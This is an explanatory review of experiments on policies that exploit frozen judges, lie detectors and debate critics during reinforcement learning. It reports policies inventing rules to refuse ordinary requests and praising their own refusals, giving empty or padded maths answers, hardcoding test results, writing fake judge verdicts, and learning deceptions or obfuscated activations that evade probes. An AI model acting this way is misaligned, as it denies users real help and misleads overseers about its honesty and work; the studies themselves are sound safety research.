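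But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs of the Llama policy, they found the same trick throughout. The policy declined an ordinary request, justified this with a rule it had made up, and added a favourable assessment of its refusal. These answers would have been useless to users. The judge had already been instructed to give very low marks to answers written to win a high score, because earlier runs had produced some. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times, sometimes to target this trick specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still approved the answers.

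The usual test of a judge, its agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers, would not have predicted these outcomes. The table reports this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold standard's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall after a peak |
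| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking scheme from the gold standard | 89.7 | Fall after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Fall after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Rise to a very high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Rise to a very high level |

The judge that agreed most with the gold standard produced policies that the gold standard rated badly, while one of the judges that agreed least produced policies with high gold scores. Only judges trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning led to high gold scores, and even among these, the judge with 1.7 billion parameters failed, as did one trained on very short reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens (word fragments) instead of 982.

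Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective. Their data do not rule out a less favorable explanation, that all the judges failed and the failure was just harder to detect in those that imitated the gold standard closely. Such a judge may also copy the gold standard's errors, and a policy that exploits those errors will get high scores from both. The other judges made errors that the gold standard did not share, so when a policy exploited those, its scores from the gold standard fell and revealed the evasion.

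### What a second judge's approval is worth

The deception also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the experiment. Liu and colleagues made it the judge on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The questions came from a different source than those in training. On the creative-writing questions, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, where 50% means as good as the reference model. Of the 28 other models in the comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, and a Llama-based model almost nine times the policy's size scored 36.4%.

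The trick worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics problems. The same policy scored 39.1% on them. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Neither Qwen policy scored this high, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

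A policy that satisfies one judge may therefore satisfy a second one without having hardened. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or deceptive. If a second judge passes 95% of good answers and 10% of deceptive ones, its approval raises the probability that the answer is good from 50% to 90%. If the same deception works on the second judge, and the judge passes 90% of deceptive answers instead, its approval raises the probability only to 51%. A developer can't determine which case applies from the judge's accuracy on a standard test set, because the test set contains none of the deceptive answers that training will produce.

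It is unclear how well this kind of deception works on other judges. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and models from one developer may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard's other default judge, because GPT-4.1 has clearer version numbers and gives more stable results. A judge from another company might have caught the deception, and a person who read a handful of the answers would have caught it.

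### Checking against an answer key

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a policy's wording can't change the answer key. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, judges that score each step of a solution. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (a small general-purpose model), on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, with a judge's score as the only reward.

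The average reward from the first judge, Skywork-1.5B, rose from about 0.1 at the start to over 0.8 by the end, but accuracy never rose above 3–4%. The reward from the second judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

The second result follows from how that judge computes its reward. It checks for the first wrong step and uses the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution, so an answer with no mathematics has no wrong step to lower its reward. The policy ended up answering every problem with the same stock sentence introducing a solution, and gave no solution after it.

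The policy's answers to the Skywork judge were long and looked like mathematics. To find out what the judge was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues took the policy's solutions to new problems and had them rephrased without changing the reasoning. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the starting model. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy in training had stayed close to zero, so this part of the gain doesn't show that the reasoning improved.

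Two earlier tests had given little sign that reinforcement learning would defeat the Qwen judge within 100 steps. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of the Qwen judge and a larger Skywork model by less than 0.1 in nearly every case, which suggested that wording hardly mattered. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward when added to a flawed solution. The search raised the reward from 0.237 to 0.954 on Skywork-1.5B, but on the Qwen judge the reward fell. Unlike the policy, which could leave out the solution altogether, the search could only add text to a flawed one.

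These runs support only limited conclusions because the policy was weak. It rarely produced a correct solution for the judge to reward, so evading the judge was nearly the only way to score higher.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result with a stronger policy, which started with an average accuracy of 34.5% on six mathematics benchmarks. The judge had 14 billion parameters and wrote out a reason for its verdict on each step. It had learned without an answer key, from the majority vote of another model's 16 checks of each solution. After training on this frozen judge's verdicts, the policy's accuracy was 47.4%. The policy couldn't influence this measure, so it had really improved. The same training with rewards from an answer key reached 43.9%, perhaps because a judge that checks the working gives less credit for right answers reached by luck.

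Rahman and colleagues had to revise the reward several times to get this result. In one version, the policy learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split simple calculations into many tiny steps. Under another formula, it put the whole solution into a single step. The researchers blocked these tricks with strict format rules and penalties on the number of steps. The judge's weights never changed, but the researchers used earlier failures to change the reward around it. The good result may also come from a run that ended before accuracy peaked, since Gao's curves also start with real gains.

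### When success and failure rise together

A gold standard can also mislead by measuring too little. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The judge was Robometer, a model that estimates from eight camera frames whether the robot carried out the instruction. The gold standard was the simulator's record of which drawers had moved.

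Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Across five training runs with Robometer, a visual judge, as the source of reward, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Training with a second visual judge, RoboReward-8B, also raised both rates. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training with either judge had gone well.

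On the usual measure, which compares a random success with a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer one, the figure is 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because most failures are attempts in which little happens, and these are easy to recognise.

The formula for training with a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. In theory, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each attempt's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score and β is the penalty's strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for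 all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

As a rough calculation, set β to 0.5 and give every attempt the average score for its type:

| Outcome | Share before training | e^(r/β) | Predicted share after training | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17.2% | 3.60 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 3.39 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 1.43 | 47% | 47.6% |

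The value of β here is arbitrary, so the close match is partly luck, but the direction doesn't depend on β. The judge only has to score the wrong drawer well above the many attempts in which nothing much happens, even if it scores the right drawer higher still.

Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the effect of training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. Before training, they predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in only one of three cube arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. They also ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per condition. The wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

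On the drawer task, total failures fell from 82.8% to 72.6% of attempts, so the policy improved by that measure. Whether it is better to use depends on how much worse it is to open the wrong drawer than to open none. A gold standard that records only success or failure misses this tradeoff because it counts both outcomes simply as failures.

As with the mathematics judge, the researchers could repair the reward once they understood the error. After each attempt, the simulator re-rendered the camera frames with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, and Robometer scored the new frames. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earned extra reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as when the simulator's record was the reward.

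### Judges that never learn from being fooled

In all these experiments, a trick that worked once kept working until the end of the run, because the judge's weights never changed. A developer who noticed the trick could retrain the judge on examples of it. The policy might then improve, find another weakness, or alternate between two tricks as in the lie-detector example. Experiments with frozen judges can't show which would happen. The repairs by Rahman and Luo and their colleagues each fixed a particular weakness, but people had to find the weakness first, and the repairs changed the reward instead of retraining the judge.

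Liu and colleagues recommend adversarial training, among other methods, to make judges more robust. In their experiment, new labels from the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, would not have helped, because it would have rated the invented refusals as excellent answers.

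## Experiments with lie detectors in the training loop

An experimenter can often check a lie detector's verdicts independently, for example by comparing the policy's answer with facts stated in the prompt. In the experiments below, as in those with frozen judges, the detector's weights stay fixed while the policy trains.

### How a detector enters training

A detector can influence training at two points. During labelling, it can flag suspicious answers so that a more careful labeller checks them, and the policy then learns from the resulting labels. During reinforcement learning, it can change the reward directly, most simply by subtracting a penalty:

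r(x, y) − λ · d(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for the task, d(x, y) is the detector's score for response y to prompt x, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Some detectors read only the text, while others are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of deception. The activations can come from the policy itself or from a frozen copy of the starting model that reads the policy's answers. With a frozen copy, the score depends only on the text, so changes in the policy's activations can't affect it.

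A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of deceptive answers it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the score needed to flag an answer raises both rates.

### Honesty and evasion from the same method

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI used a lie detector during labelling. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has a system prompt containing several facts, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the prompt records that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts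 the context.

They first trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, with correct labels, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then simulated the labelling of the rest. A cheap labeller, who prefers a plausible lie to the truth, handled the answers that the probe passed. An expensive labeller, who recognises lies, handled the answers that it flagged. An undetected deception was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected deception −1, the same payoffs as in the earlier detection-rate example. The label for each pair was random, and the truthful answer won with probability

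e^(R_t) / (e^(R_t) + e^(R_d))

where R_t and R_d are the values of the truthful and the deceptive answer. An undetected deception therefore beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected one about 12% of the time. (The paper's text gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%.)

Cundy and Gleave trained policies on these labels with two methods. In *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), they first train a reward model to predict the labels. The policy then generates eight answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. *DPO* (direct preference optimisation) trains directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and uses no reward model or answers from the policy.

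To measure honesty, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the trained policy's answers to new prompts. GPT-4o had helped write the dataset, but its classifications were not used in the reward, and they matched human labels 91% of the time. The table shows its counts for three policies on the same 100 prompts, with the original model's rate for comparison.

| Policy | Detector's true positive rate | Deceptive answers |
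|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With 100 prompts and a 91% accurate classifier, the difference between 8% and 15% means little, but 93% is far too high to be explained by measurement error. The first GRPO policy became more honest than the original model, while the second learned to deceive almost constantly in ways the detector missed.

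If the weaker detector had caught every kind of deception 57% of the time, deception would have earned about 2 − 3 × 0.57, or 0.29, and honesty would have earned more. The policy must have moved to deceptions that the detector caught much less often than its average rate. The detector still scored many of them higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms.

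GRPO's deception rate jumped to over 85% once the lie detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%. DPO's deception rate rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

The KL penalty mattered most for GRPO with a mediocre detector. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70% and the penalty's weight β was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected deceptions. As β rose, the deception rate fell towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 90%, changing β had much less effect.

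### Why accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty matter

A more accurate detector reduces the average reward for deception and leaves the reward model with fewer examples of successful deception. Out of 60,000 deceptive answers, a detector with a true positive rate of 57% misses about 26,000, while one with a 99% rate misses only 600. With so few examples, a reward model may never learn which deceptions go undetected, and then it can't reward the policy for them.

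Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second kind of reward model on the exact value of every answer. This model learned more about which lies the detector misses, and the policy became honest only with a more accurate detector. Some of the honesty in the main experiment therefore depended on how little the reward model had learned about the detector's errors, and a more capable model might learn more.

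The reward model's failure to recognise undetected deceptions is only part of the explanation. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected deceptions that this reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. Reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a jump like this because it keeps reinforcing whichever kind of answer gets slightly more reward.

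Unlike DPO, GRPO lets the policy explore during training. A GRPO policy tries eight answers to each prompt and receives a score for each, so it can find out which wording scores higher. A DPO policy sees only one pair of answers per prompt, written in advance, so it can learn that the labels often favour lies but has little chance to learn which lies get past the detector. If a policy lied as often as the labels favoured lying, its lying rate would rise linearly from 12% with a perfect detector to 73% with none. DPO's results were much closer to this pattern than GRPO's. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

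The KL penalty favoured honesty because the starting model was mostly honest. If the starting model were deceptive, the same penalty would preserve deception. A follow-up from FAR.AI, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared how well two measures predict the final policy's rate of undetected deception: the starting policy's rate, and the reward model's preference for deceptions that pass the detector. The two predictors did not differ significantly in strength in 12 of 14 groups of experiments.

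### Larger models and unfamiliar data

The follow-up repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The effect of size was hard to predict, because a probe can detect deception more easily in larger models, but larger models also make better reward models, which can represent the detector's blind spots more accurately. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers adjusted the KL penalty during each run so that every policy moved about equally far from its starting point.

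When the detector's true positive rate was 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The larger policies were more honest, not just easier to catch, because flagged deceptions were also rare when the detector was accurate. The largest model had only one training run, but the trend holds without it. Some of the improvement came from the larger models lying less before reinforcement learning began.

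Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the detector raised many more false alarms when its training data didn't match the policy's. At a true positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Probes trained on two other sets of true and false statements wrongly flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and one of them flagged at least 43% for Qwen. In another test, a probe trained on other models' writing flagged more than half of the honest answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policies still became fairly honest because expensive labellers corrected the false alarms, but reviewing so many would remove most of the savings that justify using a detector.

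Lies in DolusChat are also unusually easy to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the facts are always in the prompt, so a model that reads the text would do better than a probe. Having the facts in the prompt also allowed GPT-4o to measure honesty independently. A probe would be more useful where the text doesn't reveal the lie, but the experiment's result would also have been harder to check.

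### A detector penalty in a coding task

In FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), the detector affects the reward during reinforcement learning. The policy writes programs that must pass tests, and it can earn the reward by hardcoding the expected results instead of solving the problem. Earlier studies of detector evasion directly rewarded harmful output, whereas here the misbehaviour develops during ordinary training on a flawed reward.

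The study distinguishes three outcomes:

- The policy stays honest.
- The policy writes deceptive text while its activations change so that they no longer trigger the detector (*obfuscated activations*).
- The policy writes deceptive text that itself gets past the detector (*obfuscated policy*).

The second and third outcomes correspond roughly to the representation evasion and semantic evasion that Wong and colleagues distinguish. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the policy could evade the probe only through its text, because the probe read a frozen model.

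All three outcomes occurred. Honest policies emerged when both the KL penalty and the detector penalty were high enough. The detector penalty encouraged evasion only through the text. Obfuscated activations came from *representation drift*, a gradual change in the policy's activations during reinforcement learning that happened with or without a detector penalty.

The mathematics of *policy-gradient* methods, the family that includes GRPO, explains why the penalty has this limited effect. In their basic form, they change the weights in the direction

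E[ (r(x, y) − λ · d(x, y)) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of response y. The detector's score appears only as a number that multiplies this change. A high score makes the whole response less probable, but the formula has no term that would keep the response the same and alter the activations behind it. Training could include such a term by differentiating the detector's score with respect to the policy's weights, but policy-gradient methods treat the score as fixed.

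Any experiment with a probe that reads the policy's own activations is harder to interpret because the policy's representations drift during training. If the probe flags fewer answers after training, the policy may have become honest, the penalty may have taught it to evade the probe, or the probe may have stopped working for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Telling these explanations apart requires an independent measure of honesty and a second run without the penalty.

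A probe can still work despite drift. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on logic puzzles and rewarded one of the two possible verdicts without checking whether it was correct. When the reward for the other, checkable verdict was too low, the model learned to give the unchecked verdict even when it was false. On one version of the task, a linear probe from before training could still read the correct answer from the model's activations. However, the probe detected whether the puzzle's conclusion was true, not whether the model was being deceptive, and the training didn't penalise the model for what the probe detected.

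Training a model against a detector that reads its written reasoning carries a similar risk, since the training can make the reasoning less revealing while the model continues to misbehave.

### Detectors weaken when lying is trained in

Researchers often test lie detectors on models instructed to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested whether the same detectors work on models that lie because of their training. The researchers trained 13 models, each with a hidden belief or habit that it would deny. One model assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning confirmed that it held the belief. Without such confirmation, a model's false statement may be a reflex or an honest mistake.

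The table gives median results for three detectors that read activations or the probabilities of particular replies. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. *AUROC* is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Both are 0.5 for random guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lying | Balanced accuracy, trained lying | AUROC, prompted lying | AUROC, trained lying |
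|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but with an AUROC of 0.75 it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. The researchers had set its threshold on ordinary text, and that threshold was wrong for these models, so better calibration might recover some of the lost accuracy.

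Training wasn't the only cause of the detectors' poor performance, either. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions to produce the gender models' behaviour, the first and third detectors also performed poorly, so they were weak on this kind of lie whether it came from training or instructions. The second detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with instructions, so training probably caused its decline.

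None of these models had trained against a detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma-3 family to recognise their own lies and found a similar weakness on unfamiliar ones. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help.

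These results limit the usefulness of the advice to train only with a highly accurate detector. As in the detection-rate example, a true positive rate of 95% applies only to the mixture of lies on which it was measured. On a different type of lie, the rate may fall into the range where GRPO produced almost constant deception.

### A probe as the reward for fewer hallucinations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire got a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims in long factual answers) in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. To create training data for the probes, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted checkable claims from Gemma's answers and used web search to label each as supported or false. One set of probes learned to locate claims and estimate whether they were false. When these probes flagged a claim as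 likely false, the policy had to keep, retract or correct it.

Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades of earlier examples, scored the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by the starting model's ratings for readability and relevance. Running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini as the judge.

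The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections while the policy was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained policy's ordinary answers. The untrained model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and its own inserted corrections, so much of the total reduction came from the system around the policy.

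Prasad and colleagues tested several ways even the 10-point improvement might have been misleading. The policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the new policy's answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests their general quality was unchanged. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they were run on the frozen model's activations or the trained policy's, so drift in the policy's activations hadn't disabled them.

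The main weakness is that Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final measurements, so any errors the probes learned from it would have counted as improvements. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

Different incentives may explain why this policy improved while others evaded their detectors. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected deception earned twice the reward of a truthful answer, and in the coding task, hardcoded results earned the reward for passing the tests. In Goodfire's task, a false correction that fooled the probe earned no more than a true one with the same score. Prasad and colleagues conclude that being right was easier than evading the probe here, but they accept that further training could change this.

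### Whether to train on detectors or keep them for testing

Some researchers argue that developers should use lie detectors only to test finished models. Cundy and Gleave say it is generally unwise to optimise against monitoring measures, although they expect developers to do it to save money. The best argument for this view is that training can destroy the detector's value as evidence even while it makes deception rarer.

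Suppose that 10% of finished models are deceptive, and that a detector kept for testing flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. About 1.2% of the models that pass are then deceptive. Now suppose that training on the detector reduces the share of deceptive models to 4%, but the detector flags only 10% of those that remain. About 3.8% of the models that pass are deceptive, more than three times as many. To do as well as testing alone, training would have to reduce the share of deceptive models to about 1.2%. (All of these figures are invented.)

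The best argument for using a detector in training is that ordinary training may teach deception, and a test at the end comes too late to prevent this. If a cheap labeller prefers plausible lies, every round of training without a detector rewards them. Having an expert check a random sample would avoid the detector's blind spots, but this works only when deception is common. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% sends 45.5% of answers to an expert if half are deceptive. Checking the same share at random would make lying unprofitable under Cundy and Gleave's payoffs, and no form of lie could evade it. But if only 2% of answers are deceptive, the detector sends 2.8% to the expert and still catches 90% of the lies, while a random check of the same size catches only 2.8%.

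Using the detector only for testing still leaves some pressure to evade it. A developer whose model fails will probably change the training and test again. Repeating this until a model passes selects for models that pass, some of which may be deceptive. This selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning, which uses thousands of scores, but it gets stronger with each attempt.

Which of the two arguments is stronger depends on how much real honesty the training produces and how much it weakens detection. The experiments suggest that this loss can be small when the detector is accurate on the policy's current answers, the KL penalty is strong and the task gives no extra reward for deception. A developer who can't establish those conditions has a stronger reason to reserve the detector for testing.

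Using one detector for training and another for testing is a possible compromise, and Cundy and Gleave recommend additional held-out monitoring. But even different kinds of detectors can share blind spots. All three in the table above lost accuracy on the same trained models, although one of them doesn't read activations. Having experts check a small random sample would be a more independent test.

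## Experiments in which the critic is trained alongside the policy

Unlike a frozen judge or detector, a co-trained critic can learn from the policy's latest answers, so a trick that earns a high reward early in training may fail later. In the experiments below, the critic's training signal comes from persuading a frozen judge, from its own scores, or from an outside check of the facts, which is the only one of the three that measures whether the critic was right.

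### A solver, an opponent and a weaker judge

In a debate experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model in two roles. As the solver, it answered a competition mathematics problem. As the opponent, it read the solution and argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker judge then read the problem, the solution and the criticism, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the opponent's reward was the remaining share.

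The policy started as a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model would if its developer used the previous one to supervise its training. Both players reasoned in private, and the judge saw only their final text. Kenton and colleagues also limited the opponent to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it for going over.

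An opponent should help the judge because checking one alleged mistake takes less skill than finding it. In one debate, the solver had to minimise an expression and used the smallest value its algebra seemed to allow for one quantity. The opponent replied in under 100 words that this value was impossible, because a cubic equation that needed three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge worked through the cubic, agreed, and ruled against the solver.

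*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that training debaters made the judge more accurate, which previous training experiments had failed to show. The debaters defended assigned answers to two-choice questions, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. In the later DeepMind experiment, the solver chooses its own answer, so the results can show whether debate improves the policy itself.

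### Measuring how well the judge tells right from wrong

Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but kept them out of the reward, except in one comparison run. They used them to measure the solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability. For the judge they chose the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong.

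Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.69. Later it accepts all 70 correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, and the MCC drops to 0.27. Its accuracy falls only from 87% to 73%, but a judge that accepted every answer would score 70%. The MCC also falls if the judge rejects more correct answers, as a persuasive opponent might make it do.

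Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as a sign of reward hacking. But MCC could also fall without any hacking, because a better solver may make only subtle mistakes, which are harder to judge.

### What the opponent changed

When the judge worked alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell, and the MCC declined steadily. The solver had learned to write the verdict into its own answer. About 90% of its answers contained remarks written as if by the judge or the opponent by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%, although this version had no opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

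One problem describes a boss who adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, while the secretary always types the letter on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the solver has to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The solver counted only the orders in which letter 9 is typed next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive later. The solver then wrote that the opponent could find no flaws and called the answer an "Easy win". The judge accepted the solution.

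Such tricks transfer easily to new problems. When the solver trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but when it trained on a judge's votes, the difference was small. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

With an opponent, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

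| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and opponent | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The run with true answers shows roughly how much the policy could gain from perfect rewards. The judge alone fell 4.67 points short of it, and debate made up 2.11 of those points:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This is the "45% of the gap" that Kenton and colleagues report, and it amounts to about two more correct answers in every 100. The percentage is imprecise because it compares three judge-only runs and four debate runs with a single run on true answers. If that run's peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its uncertainty range, debate would have closed about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because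 it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't stop training at the best moment. When training continues past the peak, accuracy falls only a little with debate but a lot without it.

Slower training may account for some of the stability. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's answers. A solver that learns more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A judge-only run at the lower rate would help separate this effect from the opponent's.

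The researchers matched solvers and opponents from nearby points in training to see whether later versions beat earlier ones, and the results make slow training a less likely explanation. The opponent seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the solver at about 40%, so the solver probably wouldn't have learned the same tricks with more training. The matches also showed no clear sign that the two players were cycling through the same strategies, which theory allows.

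### A weaker judge and an extra reply

An opponent should matter more when the judge can't solve the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Without an opponent, the solver fooled this judge even faster. A critique slowed the decline in the MCC, and letting the solver answer the critique in a further round slowed it more. With that extra round, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critique alone.

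In preliminary runs, the standard judge did not benefit from the extra round of rebuttals. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debate without training the debaters, also found no benefit from rebuttals. Rebuttals may help only when debaters are trained against a judge that already has difficulty judging correctly.

The debates were less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened judge, the opponent relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution and false claims that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. The judge still gave better verdicts after reading this exchange than after reading the critique alone.

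### Whether the opponent has to learn

Kenton and colleagues also tried existing models as frozen critics in preliminary runs, which did no better than the judge alone. They conclude that training the opponent together with the solver is essential. They also tried two remedies without an opponent, but asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver number its steps lowered the peak.

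A smaller experiment casts doubt on whether the critic needs to learn. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 20. On ten programming questions, selecting for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well brought only small gains that were not statistically significant.

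Ten questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Picking from 20 answers can also reveal only tricks that the starting model already uses fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning can build up a habit, such as impersonating the judge, over many updates. A frozen critic may be enough against familiar tricks but fail against new ones, which would explain why the two results differ.

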